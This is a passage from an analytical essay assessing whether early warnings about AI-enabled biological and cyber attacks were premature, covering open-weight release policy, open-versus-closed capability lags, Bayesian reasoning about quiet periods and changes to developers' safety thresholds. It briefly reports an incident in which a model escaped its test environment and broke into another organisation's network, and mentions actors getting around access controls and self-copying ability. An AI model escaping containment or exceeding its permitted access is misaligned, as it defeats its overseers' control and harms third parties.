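In the comments, 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the policy paper's distinction between current and future models, but added that the paper's factual claims concerned models that might be indefinitely far away, while its recommendations were for now or soon. Acting early can still make sense, because nobody can recall weights after a dangerous release. A proposal by Gopal and colleagues fits this reasoning fairly well. Developers who release weights would be liable for catastrophes and would have to buy insurance, which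 would cost more for models with greater biological capabilities. In principle, the premium for a harmless model would be small.

### The US decision to wait

In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the White House on the same question. It considered restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, or accepting openness. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* favours monitoring, with no restrictions "at this time". In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) limited this advice to "currently available systems".

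NTIA's report on open-weight models took an official position of "not yet" and included a procedure for changing it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted NTIA Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the government was to collect evidence, through research and transparency among other means, evaluate it, and respond quickly if it showed specific risks. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) reports that NTIA also advised preparing policy actions for different risk scenarios.

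NTIA was less confident about the future than Gopal and colleagues. It thought the abilities of open models were difficult to extrapolate, and that the added risk would be extremely hard to measure even if those abilities could be forecast perfectly. This uncertainty is a sound reason not to claim to know when the danger will arrive, but it also makes the conditions for revisiting the decision hard to apply. Officials have to judge how much added risk is too much when they can barely measure it. They also have to decide before a model is released, since a later restriction does not affect the copies people already have.

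Two years later the government still did not restrict open weights. Mozilla, which promotes open AI, wrote in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington had recently "debated a ban and declined it". The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing closed models' cyber risks did not cover open ones.

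### Judging a release against other models

Some developers have decided whether to release a model by comparing it with those already available. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, reported OpenAI's worst-case assessment of gpt-oss. The team made a version as capable as possible in biology and hacking, but it still did worse than o3, which was below OpenAI's High capability level in both areas. They concluded that gpt-oss might be marginally better at biology than other open models but did not substantially advance what open models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss in August 2025.

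Assuming that someone will remove the safeguards is the right way to assess an open model. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because nineteen days before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had rated ChatGPT agent High for biology, even though the agent performed much like o3 on most written tests. The comparison with other open models has a different weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each of ten releases scored a hypothetical 5 percent higher than the last on some measure of ability, the total increase would be 63 percent.

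The Chinese company Moonshot AI applied a similar standard to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot then tested several models on exploiting real software flaws.

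| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) explains that Moonshot had not set out to train a model to hack. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in later training. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks, and most of the ability remained. The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3.

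This result bears on 1a3orn's suggestion that a developer could leave virology out of a model and release it safely. Gopal and colleagues had reported that further training on virology papers did not noticeably improve Spicy. If so, 1a3orn reasoned, an attacker could not easily put the knowledge back. For hacking, at least, leaving out the obvious material does much less than one might hope.

Maier praised Moonshot for publishing the comparison but pointed out that outsiders cannot check an internal test. Moonshot also defended the release by saying K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Even if that is true, two equally capable models can pose quite different risks, because an attacker who uses the closed models has to get past their safeguards and avoid having the account banned.

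### Government tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department, now does some of the monitoring that NTIA recommended. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models overall. In July, CAISI judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

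GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models CAISI tested. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were accurate, so this is evidence of weaker safeguards but not of dangerous ability.

That month, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On "The Last Ones", a simulated attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*). In a separate test of 41 tasks, the leading US models built complete exploits for 20, while K3 and GLM-5.2 built none (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

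The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Like some of the 2023 warnings, this one concerns a present danger, but it rests on a direct test of the ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by late October another open model, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before the updates reached users.

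### How far behind open models are

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary widely. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the gap at four months on Epoch AI's index of general ability, up from three in October 2025. For hacking, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap near the top of AISI's newer range for GLM-5.3.

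Estimates of how far open models lag also depend on the tests used. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* estimated a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The difference may be because developers can tune their models to public tests.

The shortest recent estimate of the lag between closed and open models is 64 days, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). That is the time from the first day a public closed model scored at least as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro to November 4, when Kimi's weights came out. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

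Looking back like this can understate how long open models take to match a particular closed model. For example, o3 came out in April 2025, and the first open model to match it in Epoch AI's scores was Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, more than nine months later.

### Working out a date

If a closed model reaches a threshold at time $t_{\text{closed}}$ and open models lag by $L$, an open model should reach the same level at about

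$$t_{\text{open}} = t_{\text{closed}} + L.$$

The table applies this to three threshold judgements. The biological estimates use Epoch AI's four-month average, with a range of two to ten months to cover the other general estimates. The cyber estimate uses the six-to-ten-month lag that UK AISI measured in 2025, because AISI's newer figure is partly based on GLM-5.2, which will be used to check the estimate.

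| Closed-model judgement | Date | Expected open equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: Anthropic cannot rule out that Claude Opus 4 has reached its threshold | May 22, 2025 | September 2025 (July 2025 to March 2026) |
| Biology: Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1 has reached the threshold for known weapons | September 1, 2026 | January 2027 (November 2026 to July 2027) |
| Cyber: OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution | February 5, 2026 | August to December 2026 |

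The cyber estimate is the easiest to check, and it was too late by one measure. GLM-5.2 was released in June 2026, seven weeks before the estimated range began, and matched GPT-5.3-Codex on UK AISI's short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, however, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. An open model can therefore match a closed one at separate skills before it can combine them in a whole attack.

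Open models also appear to have caught up with Claude Opus 4 sooner in general ability than in biology. In Epoch AI's scores, the Chinese open model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking passed Opus 4 on July 25, 2025, 64 days after Opus 4 was released. But the margin was small compared with the uncertainty in both scores, and the index does not measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon. In OpenAI's August 2025 assessment, gpt-oss was at most slightly better at biology than the open models OpenAI compared it with, and it was still behind o3. If Opus 4 was about as good as o3 at biology, none of those open models had caught up by then.

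Even with the longest lag in the table's range, an open equivalent of Opus 4 would have appeared by March 2026. Such a model has therefore probably been available for at least eight months, though nobody has shown this directly. Anthropic had only said it could not rule out the ability in Opus 4, so the same uncertainty applies to any open model that matches it.

The estimate for Mythos 5.1 is based on a firmer judgement, and most of its range is still in the future. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro had already matched Claude Fable 5.1, the public version released alongside Mythos 5.1, by November. If Kimi's biological ability has kept pace with its general ability, anyone can now download a model that meets Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. That is a big assumption. UK AISI warns that its cyber results cannot be used to judge other abilities, and CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2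 did not measure accuracy.

The absence of a biological attack will not show whether the warnings were right. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that open models able to help amateurs significantly with such an attack would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of these deaths would come from an added chance, somewhat more than 0.1 percent a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the paper says killed around 30 million people. An added chance of exactly 0.1 percent gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires either about 0.33 percent or deadlier pandemics. Even at 0.33 percent a year, the chance that eight months would pass without such a pandemic is about 99.8 percent.

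## Were the warnings premature or wrong?

A warning issued between 2022 and 2024 was premature if it described a real danger but dated it too early, and wrong if something other than the model was holding attackers back, so that better models would not have made it true. Anyone judging these warnings has to rely mainly on tests of the models and on documented attacks, because eight months without a pandemic are almost no evidence about open models.

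### Nine warnings compared

The table shows the gap, in calendar months, between each of nine warnings and the first threshold judgement in the same field. For biology, that judgement came on May 22, 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold. For cyber, it came on February 5, 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as High. Both judgements were precautionary, so neither date shows exactly when the ability arrived.

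| Warning | Date | Kind | Horizon | First threshold judgement | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina and colleagues: drug-design software can be turned to chemical weapons | March 2022 | Present danger | None | None for such software | – | Right about designing molecules, wrong about weapons |
| Check Point: unskilled criminals use ChatGPT for malware, and better attacks will follow | January 2023 | Present danger and undated forecast | None | February 2026 | 37 | Right about simple tools, premature about unskilled criminals |
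| Europol: malicious tools written by chatbots will improve | March 2023 | Undated forecast | "The coming years" | February 2026 | 35 | Right, but too vague to be early or late |
| Soice and colleagues: chatbots are already a major security vulnerability | June 2023 | Present danger | None | May 2025 | 23 | Premature |
| Amodei: AI may supply all the missing pieces of a biological attack | July 2023 | Dated | July 2025 to July 2026 | May 2025 | 22 | On time for much better help, unproven for "all" |
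| UK government: less skilled people carry out attacks once beyond them | October 2023 | Dated | To 2025 | February 2026 | 28 | On time |
| Gopal and colleagues: releasing future models' weights will do more harm than good | October 2023 | Undated forecast | None | None for an open model | – | Undecided |
| NCSC: AI makes cyberattacks more numerous and damaging | January 2024 | Dated | Two years | February 2026 | 25 | On time for damage, unclear for number |
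| Fang and colleagues: AI agents exploit known flaws on their own | April 2024 | Present danger | None | February 2026 | 22 | Premature about working out attacks unaided |

A long gap does not mean a warning was bad, because the table compares every cyber warning with the same date. The oldest warning therefore has the longest gap, whatever its content.

The four warnings about a present danger all described something AI could really do. Their claims about what an attacker could do with its output were weaker, because nobody had tested this properly. The forecasts that gave dates did better, partly because they left time for models to improve.

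Only the chemical warning looks wrong rather than premature, since better design software would not give attackers a reason to want new poisons. The "premature" verdict on the MIT exercise is provisional because it assumes that newer models give novices real help in the laboratory, as Rodriguez and colleagues expect. It should change to "wrong" if a large repeat of the 2025 laboratory trial finds no benefit.

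### Why the cyber verdicts are firmer

The first threshold judgement in cyber came after the first AI-run intrusions, whereas the first in biology came without any attack. Whether the biology warnings were premature or wrong can therefore be judged only from tests.

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic said that elaborate cyberattacks no longer required sophisticated skills, according to the broadcaster WDBO. In biology, however, it reported only five cases of possible weapons-related work, two of them involving research that enhances dangerous viruses. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quote Anthropic as saying that the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats". Anthropic thought they showed that state actors of concern were linked to significant research with both peaceful and military uses, and routinely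 got around its access controls. The 2023 warnings, by contrast, described untrained people.

A month later, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, warned that AI could change the biological threat, but said the outcome he feared had not yet occurred, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

Claims about cyberattacks have become much stronger. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reported that experts thought new models were driving a rise in attacks, with hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters". Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which a model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. The consultancy mentions no attacker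 directing the model, so the incident is evidence more of capability than of misuse. If the account is right, an AI system carried out a whole intrusion about seven months after the period in which the British government had thought fully automated hacking unlikely. Booz Allen Hamilton urges the United States to spend more on the kind of work the firm does, which is a reason for some caution about its broader claim that autonomous cyberattack "has arrived".

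### How much a quiet period should count

A formula shows how much someone's belief in a warning should fall if the predicted event has not happened yet. Let $p$ be the probability that the person initially assigned to the warning being true. Let $F$ be the chance that the event would have happened by now if the warning were true, and assume that it could not have happened if the warning were false.

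A quiet period can then come about in two ways. The warning may be true although the event has not happened yet, which has probability $p(1-F)$, or the warning may be false, which has probability $1-p$. Together these add up to $1-pF$. The new belief in the warning is the first probability as a share of the total:

$$\frac{p(1-F)}{1-pF}.$$

| $F$ | Belief after a quiet period, starting from 0.5 | Example |
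|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | The period named in the warning has not begun |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | The event should happen about once in four or five years, and one year has passed |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | The event should happen about once every seven or eight months, and one year has passed |

The top row covers Amodei's warning until July 2025. He had predicted no harm in the first two years, so two quiet years were not evidence against him. The bottom row better fits the claim that chatbots had already made serious cyberattacks easy for anyone. Thousands of criminals had access to chatbots, so if that claim were true, at least some successful attacks would have become public. With the invented figures used earlier for cyberattacks, two quiet years would reduce belief in the claim from 50 percent to 2 percent, or to 27 percent if outsiders learned of only one success in twenty.

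Biological attacks are so rare that the formula gives a very different answer. The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 1.5 percent if models could match the best team of virologists. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025. Suppose, then, that the risk has been 1.5 percent a year since the middle of that year. The chance of eighteen months without such an epidemic is

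$$0.985^{1.5} \approx 0.978,$$

or about 98 percent. $F$ is therefore only about 0.022, and someone who began at 50 percent should now be at 49.4 percent. At that rate it would take about 73 quiet years to bring the same person down to 25 percent.

Even this slightly overstates the effect. The experts put the risk of such an epidemic without AI at 0.3 percent a year, so one could occur even if the warning were false. Including that risk, belief in the warning falls only to 49.5 percent.

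Forecasters disagree widely, and a few years without a large outbreak could not settle the disagreement. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people, of whom a quarter put the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more. Eighteen months without a large outbreak would be 98.5 percent likely at a yearly risk of 1 percent and more than 99.9 percent likely at 0.005 percent.

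Tests are much more informative. The formula also works for a trial if $F$ is the chance that the trial would have detected an effect. Active Site's laboratory trial was so small that it had only about a 40 percent chance of detecting a doubling of novices' success. Someone who thought it equally likely that models doubled success or made no difference, and who learned only that the result was not significant, should have lowered the probability of a doubling from 50 to about 38 percent. At 1.5 percent a year, it would take about 34 years without an epidemic to justify the same change. The trial concerns novices' abilities, while the absence of epidemics concerns attacks and accidents, but the comparison shows why an eight-week trial is worth running.

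The forecasters reacted in roughly this way after they learned the trial's result. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell slightly, and their individual estimates, which they could now compare, moved closer together.

### Capability is not harm

Critics can fairly object that a company's judgement about a model does not confirm a prediction that people will die. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), who has worked in or near biodefence for about fifteen years, introduces a preprint about this gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

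The missing part can be estimated, but only with many assumptions. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of similar events. In its main example, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also lets them design worrying attack plans. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, which the paper equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Those figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the result depends heavily on how deadly such an attack would be as well as on what the models can do.

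Forecasters also expect harm to rise more slowly than ability. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine that 50 percent of novices could complete the core laboratory tasks instead of 5 percent. With that tenfold increase in success, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose roughly fourfold, from 0.3 to 1.3 percent.

The objection is therefore correct about predictions of harm, and no threshold judgement can show that such a prediction came true. It weakens the verdicts in the table less, because the biological warnings there were mainly about what people would be able to do. Calling the MIT warning premature means that models have since gained much of the ability it described, not that an attack is coming. For cyber, documented break-ins show that the ability has led to harm, though only in the form of theft, extortion and spying.

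### Famous warnings are a biased sample

The nine warnings are in the table because people noticed them. Dramatic claims attract more attention than careful ones, and this alone could make forecasters as a group look premature. Suppose a hundred warnings are sound and a hundred are exaggerated, and an exaggerated warning is four times as likely to become famous. Then 80 percent of the famous warnings will be exaggerated, compared with half of all warnings. The bias can also go the other way, since people like to recall warnings that came true.

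Surveys avoid much of this problem because they record everyone's answer before anyone knows which will prove accurate. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Both groups thought biological risks were less likely than either AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The questions covered biological risks in general, so the answers do not test the claims about chatbots. They do show that alarm about biology was not the typical expert view in the year ChatGPT appeared.

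The famous warnings tended to be early, but the more systematic forecasts were sometimes far too late. Most participants in the survey by Williams and colleagues expected AI capabilities in virology to arrive years later than they did, and the two worst British cyber forecasts also underestimated AI.

This bias makes the table unreliable for estimating how often AI warnings are premature, but it doesn't affect the individual verdicts. The MIT exercise, for example, lacked a comparison group regardless of how it came to public attention.

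### Safeguards arrived with the thresholds

An absence of AI-assisted biological attacks from May 2025 on could mean that the models still cannot help enough or that the safeguards are working. It is hard to tell which, because Anthropic introduced its stronger protections on the day it announced that it could not rule out the danger.

Those protections were extensive but narrow. Anthropic said its classifiers screened users' questions and the model's answers, and blocked a small class of harmful information about weapons. They targeted extended help with making a weapon, and Anthropic did not expect them to stop every attempt to trick the model or to block isolated facts that anyone could look up. They also applied only to Anthropic's models.

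Good safeguards lower $F$ in the formula, which makes a quiet period even weaker evidence about the models. In the experts' survey, strong safeguards lowered the median yearly risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent. At 0.4 percent, $F$ over eighteen months is about 0.006, and a belief of 50 percent falls to 49.8 percent.

This is a serious problem for judging whether the biological danger has arrived by now, but it matters less for the warnings of 2022 to 2024. Safeguards were weak then, and two studies that removed them, OpenAI's test of GPT-4 with biologists and the 2025 laboratory trial, found no significant benefit from using the models on their main measures. These results support "not yet" for 2023 without relying on the absence of attacks.

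### What it costs to warn too early

People still have to decide how to respond to a warning that may be premature. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make the risk impossible to reduce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. For example, once a government writes a poor test into law, companies have to keep paying for it and officials have less reason to look for a better one.

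*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published in December 2024, makes the most detailed case that this was already happening. Aidan Peppin and twelve co-authors found that popular concerns about AI and biology were "not supported by the available scientific evidence". They listed four studies in which people had tried to plan biological threats with language models. Three of these compared using the models with using the internet, and none of the three showed a statistically significant benefit.

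Peppin and colleagues' main example of misdirected policy was using computing power to measure danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They objected that smaller models can match larger ones, that specialised biological tools need relatively little computing power, and that developers can easily manipulate the share of biological data in a model's training. They wanted researchers to study the whole route to an attack, including materials, laboratories and skills. They also noted that AI safety researchers rarely cited the older literature on managing biological risks.

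Much of this has held up. The 2025 laboratory trial found that doing better on written problems did not easily translate into doing better lab work, which is what someone studying the whole route would have expected. Peppin and colleagues also avoided the opposite mistake, calling biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and writing that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

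Their advice to concentrate on models built or trained for biology, instead of all general-purpose models, was less successful. Four months later, the general-purpose o3 matched the best team of virologists, and the threshold judgements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all concerned general-purpose models. A government that had followed this advice strictly might have stopped testing the systems that improved most. But specialised tools also deserve attention. In August 2026, a Stanford team reported using a different kind of generative AI to design a synthetic virus, which Bettelheim and Owens describe as the first organism not seen in nature to come from the technology. Four of the thirteen authors worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral AI, which had a commercial interest in lighter rules, but their criticism of the early studies was sound.

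Lost credibility is harder to measure than bad policy, but an example with invented figures can illustrate its size. Suppose that a careful forecaster's dated warnings come true 80 percent of the time and an alarmist's 30 percent, and that a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be either. The listener should give the speaker's first warning a 55 percent chance of coming true. If it fails, the listener should think it only 22 percent likely that the speaker is careful, and should give the next warning, which may be the one that matters, about a 41 percent chance.

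Repeating the same time frame could have a similar effect. In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, found that 70 percent of more than 100 national security experts thought AI meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. Amodei had given the same two-to-three-year time frame in July 2023. A reader who remembers that may discount the new survey, which would be a little unfair, because different people answered and the 70 percent includes those who thought the risk had already risen.

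### What the extra time is worth

The main benefit of an early warning is time to build defences. The safeguards Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 included more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, so that stealing a model's very large files would take long enough for someone to notice. Staff had to change how they worked, and the company had to learn how data moved through its network. Anthropic began this work before it knew that any of its models needed the protections. A company that waited for proof of danger would have to do the same work with a dangerous model already in use, or delay the model.

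A rough calculation suggests how much such preparation could be worth. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* values the added risk in its main example at about $100 billion a year. Suppose that safeguards would remove nine tenths of it, in line with the experts' median estimates, but that there is only a 5 percent chance that models have reached the level in the example. The expected benefit is still

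$$0.05 \times 0.9 \times \$100\text{ billion} = \$4.5\text{ billion a year}.$$

That would pay for a great deal of testing and screening. But the same calculation can justify almost any measure if someone imagines a large enough disaster, so the 5 percent figure has to come from evidence about the models. The calculation also leaves out the value of research that the safeguards block by mistake.

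An early warning does little good if nobody uses the time it gives. In October 2024, Britain published guidance recommending that companies screen customers and orders for synthetic DNA. Two years later, according to EconoTimes, the guidance was still voluntary. Screening would help against any attacker who needs to order DNA, with or without AI, so it would have been useful even if the warnings about chatbots had turned out to be wrong.

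Measures such as screening, security work and controlled trials are the best response to a warning that may be early, because they are useful under several forecasts and governments or companies can scale them back. Broad restrictions on models are harder to justify on weak evidence, because their drawbacks are immediate and they may address the wrong obstacle. Open weights are the difficult exception, since a developer who releases them before there is proof of danger cannot recall the copies once proof arrives. This is a good reason to test a model thoroughly before releasing its weights, even when it is probably not yet dangerous.

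Most of the warnings' benefits did not depend on claiming that the danger was already present. Anthropic's 2023 study described the effect as probably small at the time but growing fast, and that was enough for the company to start preparing. The MIT exercise would have supported the same preparation if the paper about it had consistently described a possible future problem.

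## How "not yet" becomes unfalsifiable

A forecaster whose predicted disaster has not arrived can almost always say that it is still on the way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts defend such failures in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), using forecasts by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics. Participants rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, according to Collins's notes on the book, *Expert Political judgment*. The project ran for almost 20 years so that Tetlock could see how the forecasts turned out.

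### What forecasters say after a failure

Tetlock also measured how much people changed their minds. Before the outcome was known, he asked experts how likely an event would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. These answers determine how far a failure should shift someone. Suppose an expert is 70 percent sure of her view and thinks the event is 80 percent likely if she is right and 20 percent likely if her rival is. If it does not happen, her confidence should fall to

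$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.37.$$

Experts whose forecasts had failed usually changed their minds much less than their own answers required, and defended the forecast instead. The investment research site CXO Advisory lists three of these defences in its summary of Tetlock's book: the forecaster got the timing wrong, the event nearly happened, or the forecaster had bad luck. Tetlock called another defence "I made the right mistake".

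"Just off on timing" is the "not yet" explanation in its general form. *Overconfidence Biases* (De Palma, 2006) gives the example of a 1997 forecast, declassified by the US government in 2006, in which experts brought together by the CIA thought North Korea's government was likely to collapse within five years. If "likely" meant a 50 percent chance of collapse in each five-year period, the government had only about a 2 percent chance of surviving the 29 years to 2026. Someone can still say that the collapse is coming, but not that the panel was roughly right about how likely it was in each five-year period.

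A forecaster who "made the right mistake" admits the error but argues that the opposite error would have been worse. That argument can justify a decision without defending the forecast behind it. *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch* reproduces a passage from *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner, applying this distinction to the American intelligence agencies that wrongly concluded Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. According to the passage, the political scientist Robert Jervis found their conclusion reasonable though wrong, but he also found correctable errors, and fixing them would have made the agencies less certain. Similarly, the MIT chatbot exercise may have justified preparation without showing that the danger was already present.

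Any of the defences Tetlock described can be true, but he was suspicious because experts used them selectively. Those who had been right seldom said that they had nearly been wrong or had merely been lucky with the date.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it must rule something out. The prediction "AI will help someone carry out a biological attack by the end of 2027" will be false if no such attack happens by then. The prediction "AI will one day help someone carry out a biological attack" could be confirmed by an attack but never refuted, because the attack could always come later.

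Imre Lakatos, a younger colleague of Popper's, pointed out that scientists rarely drop a good theory after one failure and are often right to keep it. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They used this idea to calculate where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Lakatos called a line of theory progressive if its repairs predict new facts and some of those predictions succeed, and degenerating if its repairs only explain failures after the fact.

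### Four ways to protect a warning

The simplest way to make "not yet" unfalsifiable is to move the date. Of the warnings described so far, Amodei's comes closest to this. His June 2026 essay still placed the biological danger in the future but gave no date, although the three years he had named in 2023 were not quite over.

In a clear hypothetical case, a forecaster says every two years that there is a 70 percent chance of an AI-enabled pandemic within the next two years. If that probability were right each time, the chance of six years without such a pandemic would be $0.3^3$, or about 3 percent. Three misses in a row would therefore count heavily against the forecaster, but someone who heard only the latest forecast would not know about them.

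"Not yet" also becomes unfalsifiable when people raise the capability they say the danger requires. A weak trial result then shows only that the models in the trial were not good enough. Anthropic made a version of this argument in February 2026, when it explained why its policy had not produced more agreement about risk. It wrote that the results of an extensive laboratory trial it had supported were ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. This is a valid point about any single trial, but if trials take a year and new models appear every few months, the same reply will be available after every weak result.

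Anthropic also described a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model passed the quick biology tests, making it hard to argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. While a model stays in that zone, testing cannot refute either the claim that it is dangerous or the claim that it is not dangerous yet.

A warning can also become unfalsifiable when its defenders substitute evidence of capability for evidence of harm. Someone predicts attacks, no attacks come, and the defenders then treat a company's announcement that its model has reached a threshold as confirmation. Amodei's testimony leaves room for this, because his spoken remarks sounded more like a forecast of attacks than the written version did. A hypothetical example would be citing the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 as proof of the spoken version.

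Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse (Anthropic, 2026) described uplift as the boost in capability that AI gives an attacker, or "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". This definition combines two different measures, since an attacker can gain a great deal of ability and cause no extra harm, for example because the police make an arrest in time. A reader who sees only the word "uplift" cannot tell which of the two Anthropic measured.

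Finally, a forecaster can credit safeguards whenever nothing happens. An attack then shows that the danger was real, and a quiet year shows that the protections worked. Probability theory does not allow both to increase belief in the danger. If $D$ means that the danger is real and $A$ that an attack occurs, then

$$P(D) = P(D \mid A)\,P(A) + P(D \mid \text{no } A)\,P(\text{no } A).$$

A person's belief today is the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If an attack would make them more confident that the danger is real, a year without one must make them less confident. Someone who is 50 percent sure of the danger, would be 90 percent sure after an attack, and thinks an attack has a 10 percent chance this year should be about 46 percent sure after a quiet year. Calm may well increase confidence that, if the danger is real,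 the safeguards work, but it also fits the view that there was little to guard against.

Anthropic accidentally ran something like a test of this. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers for blocking biological weapons content did not cover the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had a model search these exchanges. The search picked out 1,197 high-risk transcripts, but the company's own staff had produced 757 of them, and deliberate safety tests accounted for another 378. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

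So the classifiers cannot explain the lack of misuse in this group, but they may still be necessary for the public. If a share $r$ of the contractors had been seeking help with a weapon, the chance of finding none among 50,000 would be about $e^{-50{,}000r}$, which is still 5 percent when $r$ is 6 in 100,000. At that rate, 10 million users would include 600 people seeking such help. The rate among the public could also be higher, because the contractors had come to do a job and the search may have missed some misuse.

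Blocked attempts at misuse are better evidence that safeguards work than an absence of incidents is. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports the company's claim that it had stopped research that could have led to biological weapons. Someone could disprove such a claim, for instance by examining the cases and finding ordinary science.

### Changes to the companies' thresholds

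If developers redefine dangerous capability whenever a model approaches it, they can keep saying "not yet" indefinitely. The thresholds closest to the 2023 warnings, which concern beginners and known weapons, have not moved much. Anthropic's standard of significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds dates from October 2024 and remains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, after forecasting its first High rating for biology but before announcing it. But the High level in its first framework already covered help for people with basic training, so the new wording probably does not explain the rating.

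Other parts of the policies changed more.

| Date | Change | Timing | Reason the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic: a model able to copy itself and survive on its own triggers extra tests, but no longer ASL-3 safeguards | Seven months before the first ASL-3 release | At the level first chosen, this ability would not need ASL-3 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | While its leading models rated Medium for persuasion | Persuasion does not meet its definition of severe harm |
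| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic: ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Eight days before the first ASL-3 release | Few employees could steal a model, and mass misuse is likelier to follow a jailbreak |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind puts more weight on added harm and less on capability alone | The month after it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, for which it could not at first rule out its biological threshold | To identify the threats that need the strictest measures |
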